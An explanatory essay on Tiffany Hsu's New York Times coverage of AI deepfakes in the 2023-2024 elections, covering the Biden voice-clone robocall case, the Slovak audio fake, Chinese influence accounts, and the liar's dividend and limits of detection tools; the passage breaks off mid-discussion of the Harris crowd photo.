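# Tiffany Hsu's reporting on AI deepfakes in the elections of 2023 and 2024

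## Who Tiffany Hsu is and what she reported

Tiffany Hsu is a technology reporter for The New York Times who covers false and misleading information. In 2023 and 2024, while countries with about half the world's people prepared for elections, she wrote about AI-generated audio, images and video used in politics. She often shared the byline with Steven Lee Myers or Stuart A. Thompson, who covered the same subject. Her stories contain three views of what such fakes would do: that they would deceive voters, that the mere possibility of them would discredit genuine evidence, and that the fear of them was overblown. These views are partly compatible, since even a fake that fools nobody can give a politician an excuse to dismiss genuine evidence.

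Hsu came to the subject from business and media reporting. She worked for the Los Angeles Times for several years, joined The New York Times in 2017, and covered advertising and media there until 2022, when she moved to the team on false information. In a memo published by Talking Biz News, two Times editors announced the move and credited her with stories on Johnson & Johnson's baby powder, the troubles of Subway's franchisees, and computer-generated influencers, a topic closer to her later work. She and her colleague Sheera Frenkel had just won a Mirror Award for reporting on misleading information about vaccines and mask mandates. One of her first pieces for the new team debunked rumors about the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas.

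According to PEN America's profile *Tiffany Hsu*, her beat covers conspiracy theories, influence campaigns and deepfake forums, as well as defenses such as fact-checking, content moderation, media literacy and regulation. AI is only one part of the beat, so her stories tend to discuss AI fakes alongside older kinds of deception. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Confronting Disinformation in the Digital Age* (2023), a panel discussion that November, she said that checking a story sometimes took her longer than reporting it, and that she talked to many sources who never appeared in print. She also said that critics accuse reporters on this beat of working for the government, and that many of these reporters face threats and online abuse.

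### Terms

A deepfake is a deceptive image, video or audio recording of a real person, made or altered with AI. *A.I. Muddies Israel-Hamas War in Unexpected Way* (Hsu and Thompson, 2023) recalls an early political case, a crude video of President Volodymyr Zelensky of Ukraine that appeared in the spring of 2022. The short definition Hsu gave her colleague Katie Glueck in *The age of artificial intelligence political ads is upon us* (2026) covers only images and video, but deepfakes can also be audio. A voice clone is synthetic speech that imitates a particular person and is built from recordings of them. One example is the 2024 robocall that impersonated President Joe Biden. A cheap fake is made without AI, by editing a clip, slowing it down or putting a false caption on an old picture. The Knight First Amendment Institute gives the example of a video of the Indian opposition candidate Rahul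 Gandhi saying that Prime Minister Narendra Modi would not win the election, from which an editor cut the word "not".

Disinformation is false or misleading content that someone spreads on purpose. Misinformation is the wider term and includes honest error. The difference is intent, as a researcher explained in an interview for Brookings. If a man knowingly passes off footage of an old war as footage of Gaza, he is spreading disinformation, but a cousin who believes the post and forwards it is spreading misinformation. Reporters can usually see a post but seldom know the motive behind it, so "misinformation" is often the safer word. An influence operation is an organized and usually concealed effort, often by a state, to shape opinion at home or in another country. One example is Spamouflage, a network of fake accounts that researchers first identified in 2019 and linked to an arm of China's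 Ministry of Public Security.

The liar's dividend is the advantage a person gains by dismissing genuine evidence as fake, once everyone knows that fakes exist. *Apocalypse later?* (Jackson and Conroy, 2024) opens with an example from August 2024, when Donald Trump falsely claimed that his opponent, Kamala Harris, had used AI to invent a crowd at one of her rallies.

Hsu's stories repeatedly mention two kinds of technical defense. A detection tool is software that estimates whether a picture, video or recording came from AI. AI or Not, a service from a six-person company in the San Francisco area, does this for images. A provenance record is information attached to a media file that shows where it came from and how it was changed, such as a signed note of which camera took a photograph and which program edited it. A provenance record makes such estimates unnecessary, but only if someone attached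 one and nobody removed it.

### Why 2024 drew attention

Kat Duffy, who moderated the Council on Foreign Relations panel, counted 83 national elections in 78 countries in 2024, affecting 3.9 billion people, or 49 percent of the world's population. She said the world would not see another election year that large until 2048. In the Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024), a pledge for announcement that February, technology companies counted more than 40 countries and more than four billion people. The population totals are close even though the country totals differ, presumably because a few very large countries account for most of the people. Both population totals probably include everyone living in those countries, including children, so the number of people who could vote was much smaller.

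The tools had also become much easier to use. Sam Gregory, who runs the human-rights group WITNESS, told the panel that making a fake no longer required computing skills. A person could type a description into an image generator or a script into a voice generator. He was concerned that, within about a year, people who weren't specialists had become able to make fake images and audio. But he thought people had often overhyped AI media during the previous five years, and he pointed out that convincing video of a complicated real-world scene was still hard to make.

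Meanwhile, social media companies were loosening their rules. X (formerly Twitter), Meta and YouTube together removed 17 policies against hate and misinformation in the run-up to 2024, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2023). That count doesn't measure how much more falsehood got through, and some of the policies may have mattered little. X's cuts to staff and data access are perhaps more telling. Layla Mashkoor of the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab said on the panel that X had dismantled its trust and safety team, which decided what users could post. X had also put a prohibitive price on the data feed that outside researchers used to trace coordinated accounts. Researchers therefore lost one of their better ways to find out who was spreading what, just as interest in election fakes peaked.

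### The stories

Hsu's main stories on fakes, foreign influence and elections in these two years were:

- January 2023, Hsu alone: *As Deepfakes Flourish, Countries Struggle With Response* (2023). China adopted broad rules on deepfakes while most other countries had few or none.
- 25 June 2023: *A.I.’s Use in Elections Sets Off a Scramble for Guardrails* (2023). Campaigns had begun to use AI-made text and pictures faster than anyone could agree on limits. Hsu later spoke of its example from Toronto as part of a story "we wrote".
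- Mid-2023, with Thompson: a test of detection tools for images, which often failed. Hsu described it that July on a podcast from a Washington think tank, CSIS's *Distrust of Everything* (2023).
- 28 October 2023, with Thompson: *A.I. Muddies Israel-Hamas War in Unexpected Way*. AI fakes of the war were few, but people used the idea of them to reject real images.
- November 2023: *Can Taiwan continue to fight off Chinese disinformation?*, the title in The Japan Times' list of stories by Tiffany Hsu. Taiwanese fact checkers prepared for a presidential election in which one candidate, Lai Ching-te, had already been the target of an audio deepfake.
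- 9 January 2024, with Thompson and Myers: *Elections and Disinformation Are Colliding Like Never Before in 2024*. Hsu, Thompson and Myers (2024) described a year of elections that coincided with state influence operations, extremism, better AI and weaker moderation.
- April 2024: *China’s advancing efforts to influence the US election raise alarms*. Covert Chinese accounts posed as American supporters of Trump.
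- October 2024, with Myers: *Some of the web's sketchiest sites share an address in Iceland*. A company in Reykjavik let the people behind scams and disinformation sites hide their identities.

Only the first four articles are mainly about AI. In the later ones, AI is one element among several, and people seemed to be running the Chinese accounts of April 2024.

### The January 2023 story on deepfake laws

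In the earliest of these stories, Hsu reported that governments in most places could do very little about deepfakes. Forgers had already used a fake Elon Musk to promote a cryptocurrency scam, digitally undressed more than 100,000 women on the messaging service Telegram, and stolen millions of dollars from companies by imitating executives on the phone. Elections were still a small part of the problem.

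China hoped to be the exception, and that month its government adopted rules requiring manipulated material to have the subject's consent and carry a digital signature or watermark (a mark that identifies it as synthetic). Companies that offer deepfake services must also provide ways to "refute rumors". Hsu gave the fear of censorship as one reason why few other countries had acted. A government that decides what counts as a rumor can use such a rule against true statements. Another reason was that the worst abusers are hard to catch because they work anonymously, adapt quickly and post across borders, so China would have trouble catching them too.

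Elsewhere Hsu found mostly stalled proposals. British and European Union plans had yet to become law. In the US Congress, Representative Yvette Clarke, a New York Democrat, had proposed a bill in 2019 and again in 2021 that would require watermarks or labels on deepfakes, but it had never come to a vote. Clarke called her bill "a protective measure" and the Chinese rules "more of a control mechanism", although a compulsory mark on synthetic media is central to both. A few states had laws, mostly on political or pornographic deepfakes. Marc Berman, who sponsored some of California's laws, knew of no lawsuit or fine under them. The one effect he could name was that a deepfake app had removed its imitation of Trump before the 2020 election. Hsu told Glueck that 26 states regulated political deepfakes as of December 2025, but she thought it "debatable" whether those laws could be enforced effectively.

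The free-speech objection came from David Greene, a lawyer at the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation. The foundation wanted legislators to leave deepfakes to the technology companies or rely on existing laws against fraud, copyright infringement, obscenity and defamation. Greene argued that government intervention would almost always restrict harmless material too, and that people would hold back legitimate speech as a result. Hsu's examples give his argument some support. Dutch police had animated a likeness of a 13-year-old murder victim to revive a cold case from 2003, and satirists and film actors used the same technology. Other experts worried that a compulsory label could make fair political satire look less trustworthy.

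Greene's preferred remedy has the same problem as the new laws, though. A person who wants to sue for fraud or defamation must first find the forger, and a California lawyer had written in 2021 that certain deepfake rules were "functionally unenforceable" because abusers cover their tracks so easily. Platforms avoid this problem because they can take down a post without knowing who made it. Meta, TikTok, YouTube and Reddit already banned misleading deepfakes, but such bans work only if somebody can recognize a deepfake.

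Researchers at RAND, a policy research organization, asked more than 3,000 people to pick out the manipulated videos from a set that included a deepfake of the climate activist Greta Thunberg denying that climate change exists. The participants were wrong more than a third of the time. Several dozen machine learning students at Carnegie Mellon University did better, but were still wrong in more than 20 percent of cases. If each answer was a choice between real and fake, guessing would be wrong half the time, so people had some ability to spot fakes, but not enough to rely on. They also knew to look for fakes, and someone scrolling through a feed without that warning may well do worse. Being fooled by a deepfake does not necessarily change someone's vote, however, and RAND did not measure whether it does. Jared Mondschein, a physical scientist at RAND, concluded that until detection improved,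 it would be "really hard" for legislation to be effective.

### Telling Hsu's views from her sources'

Greene's objection and Mondschein's pessimism are their own. Hsu quoted both men, which shows little more than that she thought they were worth hearing. Predictions she attributed to unnamed experts are not necessarily her views either. In January 2023 she wrote that some experts expected as much as 90 percent of online content to be synthetic within a few years, but she neither endorsed nor disputed the forecast. Her unattributed statements, such as her remark in the same story that laws or bans "may struggle to contain" the technology, come closer to her own judgment, though even these passed through editors and often co-authors. Bylines can also be incomplete. The Oman Observer's reprint of the January 2024 story names only Hsu and Myers and leaves out Thompson.

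Interviews are better evidence of what Hsu thinks, because she speaks for herself in them. She gave CSIS her own opinion that many of the policy proposals being considered at the time were "pretty toothless". But much of what she says in interviews is still reporting. When she said in the same conversation that experts were "running scared", she was describing their state of mind, and we can't tell from that whether she shared it. Interviews are also less exact than print, because she answers from memory, as she sometimes says, and can't check details repeatedly before they go out.

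On the Council on Foreign Relations panel, Hsu explained why her printed stories contain so many qualifications. She said her team avoids declaring that a recording is authentic or AI-made because "frankly, we can't tell a lot of the times". It tries to report what most of the evidence seems to show and how the reporters reached that conclusion. Omitting a "probably" when quoting one of these stories therefore changes what she reported.

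## The warning that fakes would deceive voters

The first argument for this warning is that fakes had become cheaper to make. Faking a politician's speech once took a skilled impersonator or painstaking editing, but by 2023 a voice-cloning service could do it from a typed script. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, argued that generative AI (software that produces text, pictures or sound on request) would let people deceive voters more cheaply, quickly and widely. It also conceded that nobody yet knew how much this would change voter suppression in 2024.

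A fake is harder to answer when it appears just before an election. The campaign has to hear about it, establish that it is false and reach the people who believed it. With two days left, the correction may arrive after they have voted. Hsu told Glueck that campaigns are "on the back foot" once a convincing deepfake is circulating, because voters often form an impression quickly and don't return for a fact-check. On this argument, a fake that wouldn't survive expert scrutiny can still work if it deceives voters until the polls close.

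Audio makes the problem worse because it offers little to inspect. When Glueck asked what voters should look for, Hsu listed unnaturally smooth images, mismatched reflections in the eyes, strange blinking, odd hairlines and backgrounds that break the laws of nature, such as cars that blended into one another in a video of a supposed explosion in Bahrain. These clues are all visual, so they don't help with a voice on the phone, and a poor line can hide flaws that a careful listener might otherwise notice.

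Most people don't yet have software that can dependably identify fake audio for them. Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, described Brennan Center tests of popular chatbots between February and August 2026. Most could not identify AI-made images, audio or video, even when they had made the material themselves. Chatbots aren't specialized detection tools, so the result mainly concerns what a voter would learn by asking one.

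### Campaign material in 2023

The June 2023 story, which Hsu wrote with Myers, was mostly about campaigns that used AI openly or semi-openly in their own material. Political Wire's *AI in Elections Sets Off a Scramble for Guardrails* (2023) quotes their description of a "slow drip" of AI-made fundraising emails and promotional images that had become "a steady stream" within a few months. They wrote that political consultants, election researchers and lawmakers considered new rules urgent.

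Their Toronto example was Anthony Furey, a mayoral candidate who wanted to clear homeless encampments. His platform included AI-made pictures of tents in a park and of a seated woman with two arms crossed and a third touching her chin. CTV News reported the extra arm in *Three-armed person mistakenly exposes AI-generated images in Toronto mayoral platform*. According to Vice's *Anti-Homeless Mayoral Candidate Uses AI to Create Fake Images of Blight*, one poll had Furey in fifth place and another had him in third, with Olivia Chow ahead in all of them. Chow won the day after the Times story came out.

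Furey's pictures show how cheap the tools had become, but they are weak evidence of deception. They weren't deepfakes, since they did not imitate a real person. Toronto did have encampments, so a voter who mistook the picture of tents for a photograph was perhaps not very wrong about the city. A commentator who spoke to CTV News worried that people will believe a synthetic scene when a politician has already supplied the context. New Zealand's National Party had similarly used AI-made images that spring, showing thieves ransacking a store and a woman looking fearfully out of a window.

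Other examples in the story were even further from forgery. In *A Simulacrum of Solace*, an opinion column responding to the story, Jacob (2023) singled out the Democratic Party's AI-drafted fundraising messages, which often brought in more engagement and donations than messages written entirely by people. Jacob said this was hardly fakery, which seems right. He also argued that a ban would drive the technology underground, so that "only outlaws would have AI". That is a reasonable objection to a rule aimed at anonymous forgers, but it is weaker against a rule for candidates' own advertisements, because a campaign that publishes an ad under its own name is easy to find.

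Disclosure rules of that narrower kind were already before Congress. Representative Clarke, whose earlier deepfake bills had never come to a vote, introduced a bill on May 2, 2023, that would make candidates disclose their use of AI, and three senators introduced a version on May 15. Federal legislation on political deepfakes was still "essentially nonexistent" more than three years later, according to Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026), although many states required disclosure in potentially deceptive ads.

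The example closest to the warning came from Chicago. A Twitter account calling itself Chicago Lakefront News posted a voice clone of Paul Vallas, a candidate for mayor, that made him seem to condone police violence. Fortune (2023) reported that the account was only days old and the post was soon deleted, but thousands of people had already seen it and some apparently believed it. Vallas lost the runoff in April, but Fortune, which called the clone a "scary preview" of 2024, did not credit it with a significant influence on the result.

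Josh Goldstein is a researcher at CSET, a Georgetown University center that studies security and technology. He warned Hsu and Myers of a different danger, that people who can't trust their eyes and ears may give up on finding out what is true. That could happen even if no single fake fooled many people.

### Slovakia and Taiwan

By January 2024, the concern had a precedent in Slovakia. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organization, told Hsu, Thompson and Myers that the year ahead looked like a "perfect storm of disinformation". He thought that nearly every democracy was under stress regardless of technology. Lawrence Norden, who ran the Brennan Center's elections program, feared that people would use AI to imitate material from election offices, or to manufacture a late surprise like Slovakia's.

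Two days before Slovakia's election on September 30, 2023, a recording began to spread on Facebook in which two voices discussed how to rig the vote, partly by buying votes from the Roma minority. One voice sounded like Michal Šimečka, the leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, and the other like Monika Tódová, a well-known journalist. Šimečka and Tódová both said the conversation had never happened, and fact-checkers at the news agency AFP found signs of AI manipulation. But for 48 hours before an election in Slovakia, politicians and the media are supposed to refrain from campaigning. The rule is meant to give voters some peace, but it also made a prominent public rebuttal difficult.

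Facebook's rules were little help either, because its parent company, Meta, had a manipulated media policy that covered AI-made video but not audio. Michael McConnell, a co-chair of the Oversight Board that reviews Meta's decisions, criticized this gap in February 2024, in remarks carried by the public radio station WYSU (2024). He called audio fakes "one of the most potent forms of electoral disinformation" in the world.

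Progressive Slovakia finished second with about 18 percent of the vote, behind Smer with about 23 percent. Smer's leader, Robert Fico, had campaigned against military aid to Ukraine. Some commentators asked whether this was the first election that a deepfake had swung. Nobody knows reliably how many people heard the recording, in part because copies also spread through messaging apps, where outsiders can't count listeners.

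Lluis de Nadal and Peter Jančárik argued in *Beyond the Deepfake Hype* (2024) that the deepfake does not explain the outcome. In their account, many Slovak voters were already receptive to pro-Russian disinformation, partly because of low trust in institutions, and prominent politicians had spent years spreading it. Such voters could be persuaded that liberals cheat without a synthetic recording. De Nadal and Jančárik thought researchers should pay more attention to messaging apps and to the politicians who amplify falsehoods.

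The margin of victory also supports their reading. Smer finished about five percentage points ahead. To decide who came first, the recording would have had to move about 2.5 percent of all voters directly from Progressive Slovakia to Smer, or lead about 5 percent to leave Progressive Slovakia for a third party or not vote at all. That would be a large effect for one clip in two days, especially since Smer had led most polls for months. The recording may still have had a smaller effect, which would be hard to rule out without a survey of people who heard it.

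In Taiwan, a recording surfaced months before the vote in which a voice resembling the candidate Ko Wen-je criticized his rival Lai Ching-te. There was time to examine it, and Taiwanese investigators judged that it was probably a deepfake. The fact-checkers in Hsu's November 2023 story said they were ready for Beijing but still worried, according to the story's summary in The Japan Times. Lai won the election in January 2024.

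### How the Biden robocall worked

The best-documented case began less than two weeks after the January story. On January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of people in the state received a call in what sounded like President Biden's voice. The voice said that Republicans were pushing Democrats and nonpartisan voters to take part in the primary, called this "a bunch of malarkey", a favorite phrase of Biden's, and asked listeners to "save your vote for the November election". This implied that people who voted in the primary would lose their vote in November, but they could vote in both.

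The man behind it was Steve Kramer, a consultant with decades of campaign experience. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone calls in the United States, obtained his emails, so the FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024) contains an unusually exact timeline:

- Friday, January 19: Kramer asked Voice Broadcasting, a company that delivers recorded messages by phone, for a Sunday-night run of about 25,000 calls.
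- Saturday, 8:57 a.m.: he emailed a script to an acquaintance who knew AI tools. At 10:13 a.m. the acquaintance sent back two versions of the recording, made with software from the company ElevenLabs. Kramer's father paid $150 for the work that day.
- Sunday: Kramer told Voice Broadcasting which number the recipients should see. By 7:12 p.m. it had placed 9,581 calls, some to people and some to answering machines.

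The acquaintance was Paul Carpenter, a street magician in New Orleans. Carpenter told NBC News that the recording had cost $1 and taken less than 20 minutes to make. The emails fit his account, since they leave a little over an hour between the script and the finished recording. Kramer put his total spending at about $500 (Ramer, 2024, *The voice in a robocall sounded like Biden*). In *Statement of Commissioner Geoffrey Starks* (2024), Starks, an FCC commissioner, stressed how little the scheme had required. But Kramer also needed a voter list, a calling company and some knowledge of how campaigns work, all of which he already had.

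Biden had not filed for the New Hampshire ballot, and his supporters were running a write-in campaign. Kramer looked up the filings of a committee behind that campaign and made his calls appear to come from the phone number of its treasurer, a former chair of the state Democratic Party. He later told investigators that people in New Hampshire were more likely to answer a local number. Showing a false number in this way, called spoofing, doesn't require AI, but here it gave the fake voice a plausible sender.

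It also helped expose the fake. With Kramer's permission, Voice Broadcasting had added a sentence telling listeners to phone the same number if they wanted no more calls. Anyone who did so would reach the household of a person who knew the call was false. The treasurer emailed the state attorney general's office at 9:11 on Monday morning. NHPR's *NH authorities investigating robocall that uses artificially created Biden voice* reported that the attorney general announced an investigation that day and told voters to disregard the message. The White House confirmed the same day that Biden had not recorded it.

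So a rebuttal was possible in less than two days, at least when the victim was the president and the false claim was easy to check, though it may not have reached everyone who had answered the call. Biden won easily as a write-in candidate, which Kramer cited as a sign that the call had not suppressed turnout. The wide margin shows that the call did not change the winner, but it is poor evidence about turnout, because a few hundred people could have stayed home without visibly affecting the margin.

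Finding the culprit took longer. Investigators traced the calls back from Lingo Telecom, the first provider to carry many of them, to a company called Life Corporation, then to Voice Broadcasting and its client. Phone and business records, not analysis of the voice, led them to Kramer, though the security firm Pindrop did work out which company's software had produced the voice. Someone who posts a fake clip from a throwaway account leaves fewer such records. The public learned Kramer's name in late February, when Carpenter told his story to NBC News.

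Kramer then said he had meant the call as a warning about AI. He had worked for Representative Dean Phillips, who was challenging Biden for the nomination, but said he had acted alone, and the Phillips campaign denied any part in it. He told Ramer he had planned to keep quiet until after the South Carolina primary, and he estimated that his $500 had bought $5 million worth of news coverage. The coverage is consistent with his story, but also with the possibility that he had a more ordinary motive and thought of the warning afterward.

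None of Hsu's main stories from 2024 is about the robocall, and she may not have written about it that year. She brought it up in her 2026 interview with Glueck as an example of the calls that the FCC had banned.

### Fines, a ruling and an acquittal

The FCC issued the ban on February 8, 2024, less than three weeks after the calls. It ruled that an existing law, the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, which restricts calls with an "artificial or prerecorded voice", also applies to AI-generated voices. "Ban" is slightly imprecise, because the act allows such calls in some circumstances, such as when the recipient has agreed to them.

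The FCC fined Kramer $6 million that September for using a false caller number. It relied on the Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009, which forbids spoofing with intent to defraud or cause harm, whatever the call contains. The commission treated the cloned voice as further evidence of his intent, but in principle he could have received the same fine if he had used a human impressionist. Kramer never gave the FCC a substantive answer, and one commissioner dissented. Lingo Telecom agreed to pay $1 million in a separate settlement.

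In the criminal case, however, a jury acquitted Kramer on all 22 counts on June 13, 2025, according to NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025). In May 2024 the New Hampshire Department of Justice (2024) had announced 13 felony charges of voter suppression and 13 misdemeanor charges of impersonating a candidate, based on 13 residents who had received the call. By the trial there were 11 of each. Kramer admitted creating the calls and testified that he had intended a "good deed". His defense, according to CBS News, tried to turn the jury's anger toward the Democratic National Committee, which had taken away New Hampshire's traditional early place in the nominating calendar at Biden's request.

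The jurors could have acquitted him without thinking the voice was real or the call harmless. They may have believed his account of his motive, or doubted that the state's laws covered what he had done. But the prosecutors lost despite having a confession, a paper trail and a named defendant, which is far more than they could expect in most deepfake cases.

A civil suit was more successful. The League of Women Voters, a voting-rights group, and several individual voters had sued Kramer and the three companies. The companies settled. Life Corporation and Voice Broadcasting acknowledged in a May 2025 court filing, published by the League of Women Voters (2025), that the call "had the potential to intimidate voters". A federal court then ruled that Kramer had violated the Voting Rights Act, the Telephone Consumer Protection Act and two state laws. It awarded damages to three voters and permanently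 barred him from making such calls. The court entered a default judgment because Kramer never appeared. No one argued his side, so the ruling is a weaker precedent than a contested one would be, though the League called it a critical precedent.

### The Chinese accounts of April 2024

Hsu's April 2024 story, which the Bangkok Post reprinted, also dealt with impersonation, but of ordinary Americans. One account on X described its owner as "a father, husband and son" who was "MAGA all the way!!" The owner of another posed as a 43-year-old Trump supporter in Los Angeles, using a photograph from a Danish man's travel blog. Researchers linked the accounts to Spamouflage, the Chinese network of fake accounts, through clues such as earlier posts in Mandarin and phrases like "how dare?"

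AI had a small part in this. The accounts shared fake images of Biden in a prison jumpsuit, and the story mentions fast-advancing AI among the difficulties of countering false claims. But the biggest success it describes involved a clip from RT, the Russian state network. In February 2024 an account using the false identity "MAGA 2024" shared the clip with the false claim that a gangster with neo-Nazi views was fighting for Ukraine on orders from the CIA and Biden. The next day the podcaster Alex Jones shared the post with his 2.2 million followers.

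Microsoft's threat analysts saw AI as a larger part of China's effort. They reported in the same week that China had increased its use of AI-generated content, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *China using AI to divide voters in US ahead of presidential election* (2024). Greater use did not necessarily mean greater effect, and earlier Chinese campaigns had mostly gone unnoticed. Elise Thomas of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, the research group that found the pro-Trump accounts, told Hsu that this "could be the beginning of them waking up and being effective". Her evidence was that real users had begun to respond. But the group had found only a handful of such accounts, and a Facebook page at the center of a related network had 3,000 followers.

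The story also suggested that Beijing might prefer a second Trump term, but sensibly cautioned that the campaign's overall political tilt was unclear. By the eve of the election, DFRLab's *Trends in China’s US election interference illustrate its longer game* (2024) had concluded that China did not seem to have a favorite for president, probably because it regarded both candidates as hostile. Much of China's covert effort had gone into attacking members of Congress it considered especially critical of the Communist Party, including Senator Marco Rubio and Representative Michael McCaul.

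## The warning that real evidence would be dismissed as fake

Besides the Chinese accounts of April 2024, which tried to make people believe something false, Hsu reported on the risk that people would reject something true. Two American law professors, Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron, coined the term "liar's dividend" in *Deep Fakes* (2018) for the advantage liars gain when people doubt real evidence.

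The process starts when people learn that software can fake a voice or a face. Later a genuine recording embarrasses a politician, who says AI made it. Listeners who can't check may suspend judgment, and their doubt protects the politician even if few of them fully believe the denial. As *Deepfakes and Democracy (Theory)* points out, supporters can also claim the recording is fake, so the politician doesn't always have to lie.

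Such denials are older than convincing AI. In 2017 the American mayor Jim Fouts called recordings of his own offensive remarks "phony, engineered tapes", an example given by Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*. What AI might add is plausibility. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) expresses this as a probability. Suppose a voter believes that a share *p* of recordings is fake, and uses a detection tool that flags a share *s* of fakes and wrongly flags a share *f* of genuine recordings. If the tool does not flag a recording, the chance that it is genuine is

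$$\frac{(1-p)(1-f)}{(1-p)(1-f)+p(1-s)}$$

The liar's dividend is one minus this number. In an invented example, a tool catches 80 percent of fakes and wrongly flags 10 percent of genuine recordings. If the tool does not flag a recording, a voter who thinks that 5 percent of recordings are fake should give a denial about a 1 percent chance of being true. If the voter thinks half are fake, the chance rises to 18 percent. The dividend depends on how common the voter believes fakes are, even if that belief is wrong, so alarming news coverage could increase it too. Real voters also consider who is speaking and which party they belong to, which this simple version leaves out.

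### The October 2023 story

Hsu wrote most fully about this idea in covering the war between Israel and Hamas. Three weeks after Hamas attacked Israel on October 7, 2023, she and Thompson reported that researchers had found relatively few AI fakes of the conflict and even fewer convincing ones. One fake, in a post with 1.8 million views, showed soccer fans in Madrid holding an enormous Palestinian flag, but users noticed the distorted bodies. An account linked to Hamas shared a picture of a camp for displaced Israelis in which the Israeli flag had two stars instead of one. Alex Mahadevan, director of the media literacy program MediaWise, said that people who wanted to deceive others mostly reused footage of older wars and disasters.

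Footage with no sign of AI received far more suspicion. Some users called a news conference by the director of a bombed hospital in Gaza "A.I. generated", although several sources had filmed it from different positions and a forger would have had to make all those versions agree. Hsu and Thompson reached no conclusion about audio released by the Israeli military, which described it as a wiretapped conversation between two Hamas members. Some listeners thought it was fake, and The New York Times, the BBC and CNN had not verified it. It is reasonable to doubt an unverified recording from one side in a war, and that doubt helps a liar only if the recording is genuine.

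Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, told Hsu and Thompson that a handful of fakes is enough: "you poison the well and everything becomes suspect". This would explain how AI could matter so much in a war with so few convincing fakes. *Do deepfake videos undermine our epistemic trust?*, an analysis of tweets about the war in Ukraine, also found that deepfakes had made people doubt real videos. But it looked at tweets that discussed deepfakes, so it doesn't show how common such doubt was among everyone else. It is also hard to know how many of the people who said "AI" in October 2023 would have said "staged" or "Photoshop" ten years earlier.

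### The photograph and the detection tool

In the first days of the war, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu of Israel posted photographs on X that he said showed babies Hamas had murdered and burned. The conservative commentator Ben Shapiro shared one of them, and users repeatedly accused him of spreading an AI fake. They offered as proof a screenshot from the small company AI or Not's image detector, which had labeled the picture "generated by AI". A post that relied on the screenshot drew more than 21 million views before it came down.

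The company later corrected itself on X, saying that the result was "inconclusive" because someone had compressed the image and obscured identifying details, and that it had refined the detector. Several AI specialists concluded that the technology was probably not involved, but by then the doubts had spread widely. *Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces* (2025) cites a firmer finding by another company, Adversa, which judged the photograph of the burnt body real and a rival version showing a dog digitally altered, but this did not establish who had died or how.

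Nobody knows how many of the 21 million views came from people who believed the post. The screenshot gave those people what looked like a laboratory result, which a bare denial would not have done. The company's chief executive, Anatoly Kvitnitsky, told Hsu and Thompson that he and his colleagues had asked themselves whether they were "causing more confusion, more chaos", but they kept the service running.

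Ordinary editing can also lead people to dismiss real photographs as fake. *Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces* describes an Israeli journalist who enlarged low-resolution photographs with software that probably used AI. The enlarged pictures looked synthetic, and commenters accused the journalist of posting fakes. There is no longer a simple answer to whether AI made such a picture, because a camera recorded the scene and software filled in some of the detail.

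Detectors were still causing this kind of trouble in 2026. That March, after rumors of his death, Netanyahu posted a video from a coffee shop in which he held up both hands, as if inviting skeptics to count his fingers. According to Al-Monitor's *What's real anymore?* (2026), the video only led to new theories. The Oman Observer's printing of the same story, also titled *What's real anymore?*, reported that one detection tool rated the video "96.9 percent AI-generated" while others reached the opposite conclusion. When tools disagree, people who want to reject a video can cite whichever one supports them.

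### Detection or provenance

Experts disagreed about how much to expect from better detectors. Henry Ajder, a specialist in synthetic media, told Hsu and Thompson that detectors could help as part of a larger set of tools but were dangerous if treated as the final word. Chester Wisniewski of the security firm Sophos called proving what is fake "a pointless endeavor" and wanted to validate what is real instead. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group, was working on provenance records to do this. Hsu and Thompson cautioned that such solutions were far from perfect, noting that two groups of researchers had recently found existing watermarks easy to remove or evade.

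Provenance records help most when the person who made the recording wants credit for it. In the model from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, no one gains a liar's dividend from a signed recording, because a forger can't produce the signature. But once most genuine recordings are signed, an unsigned one looks more suspicious. If 90 percent of genuine recordings are signed in the invented example with 5 percent fakes, the chance that an unsigned recording the tool did not flag is fake rises from about 1 percent to about 10 percent.

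This is awkward because an incriminating recording often comes from someone who would rather stay anonymous. Jackson and Conroy also worried that labels on phone pictures could reveal who took them. A leaker might therefore have to risk their safety to be believed. I don't see an easy solution, though journalists can sometimes verify a leak by other means.

### What Hsu said in her own voice

Hsu had described the liar's dividend three months before the war story, in the July 2023 interview with CSIS. She imagined a politician photographed taking drugs, who could simply say that AI made the picture, "and who's to say that he or she is wrong?" She credited the worry to experts but supported it partly with her own reporting. She and Thompson had tested detection tools on an AI-made picture of a monster about 20 feet tall standing beside two ordinary people, and none of the tools recognized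 it as AI-generated on the first pass.

Her example applies best when there is only one picture and no witnesses. If other people were in the room or had cameras, reporters don't need a detector to check whether the picture is fake.

She also warned that people might not believe honest denials. President Zelensky had quickly disowned the crude deepfake of him in 2022. If a better one appeared now, Hsu said, it could be realistic enough for people to say that he was lying when he denied it. Voters would then have little reason to trust any politician who called a recording fake, whether or not the politician was telling the truth.

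Hsu shared Josh Goldstein's worry that people would give up on the truth, and predicted "a society of skeptics" if misinformation went unchecked. But in the same interview she described people who were too trusting. Some users posted pictures and openly said that AI had made them, and commenters still asked which camera they had used. Perhaps people are careless with pictures that don't matter to them and suspicious of ones that threaten their side.

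### The Harris crowd and a Sudanese recording

The best-known election case came on August 11, 2024, when Donald Trump wrote that Kamala Harris had "A.I.'d" a crowd at the Detroit airport and that nobody had been there. Local reporters estimated that about 15,000 people had attended her rally on August 7. CBS News' *Trump falsely claims Harris campaign used AI to fake crowd in Detroit* (2024) examined what the campaign said was the original photograph. Its metadata, technical details stored in the file, showed that an iPhone had taken it at 6:28 p.m. on the day of the rally. The version online was brighter and cropped but showed no sign of AI. News agencies had similar pictures.

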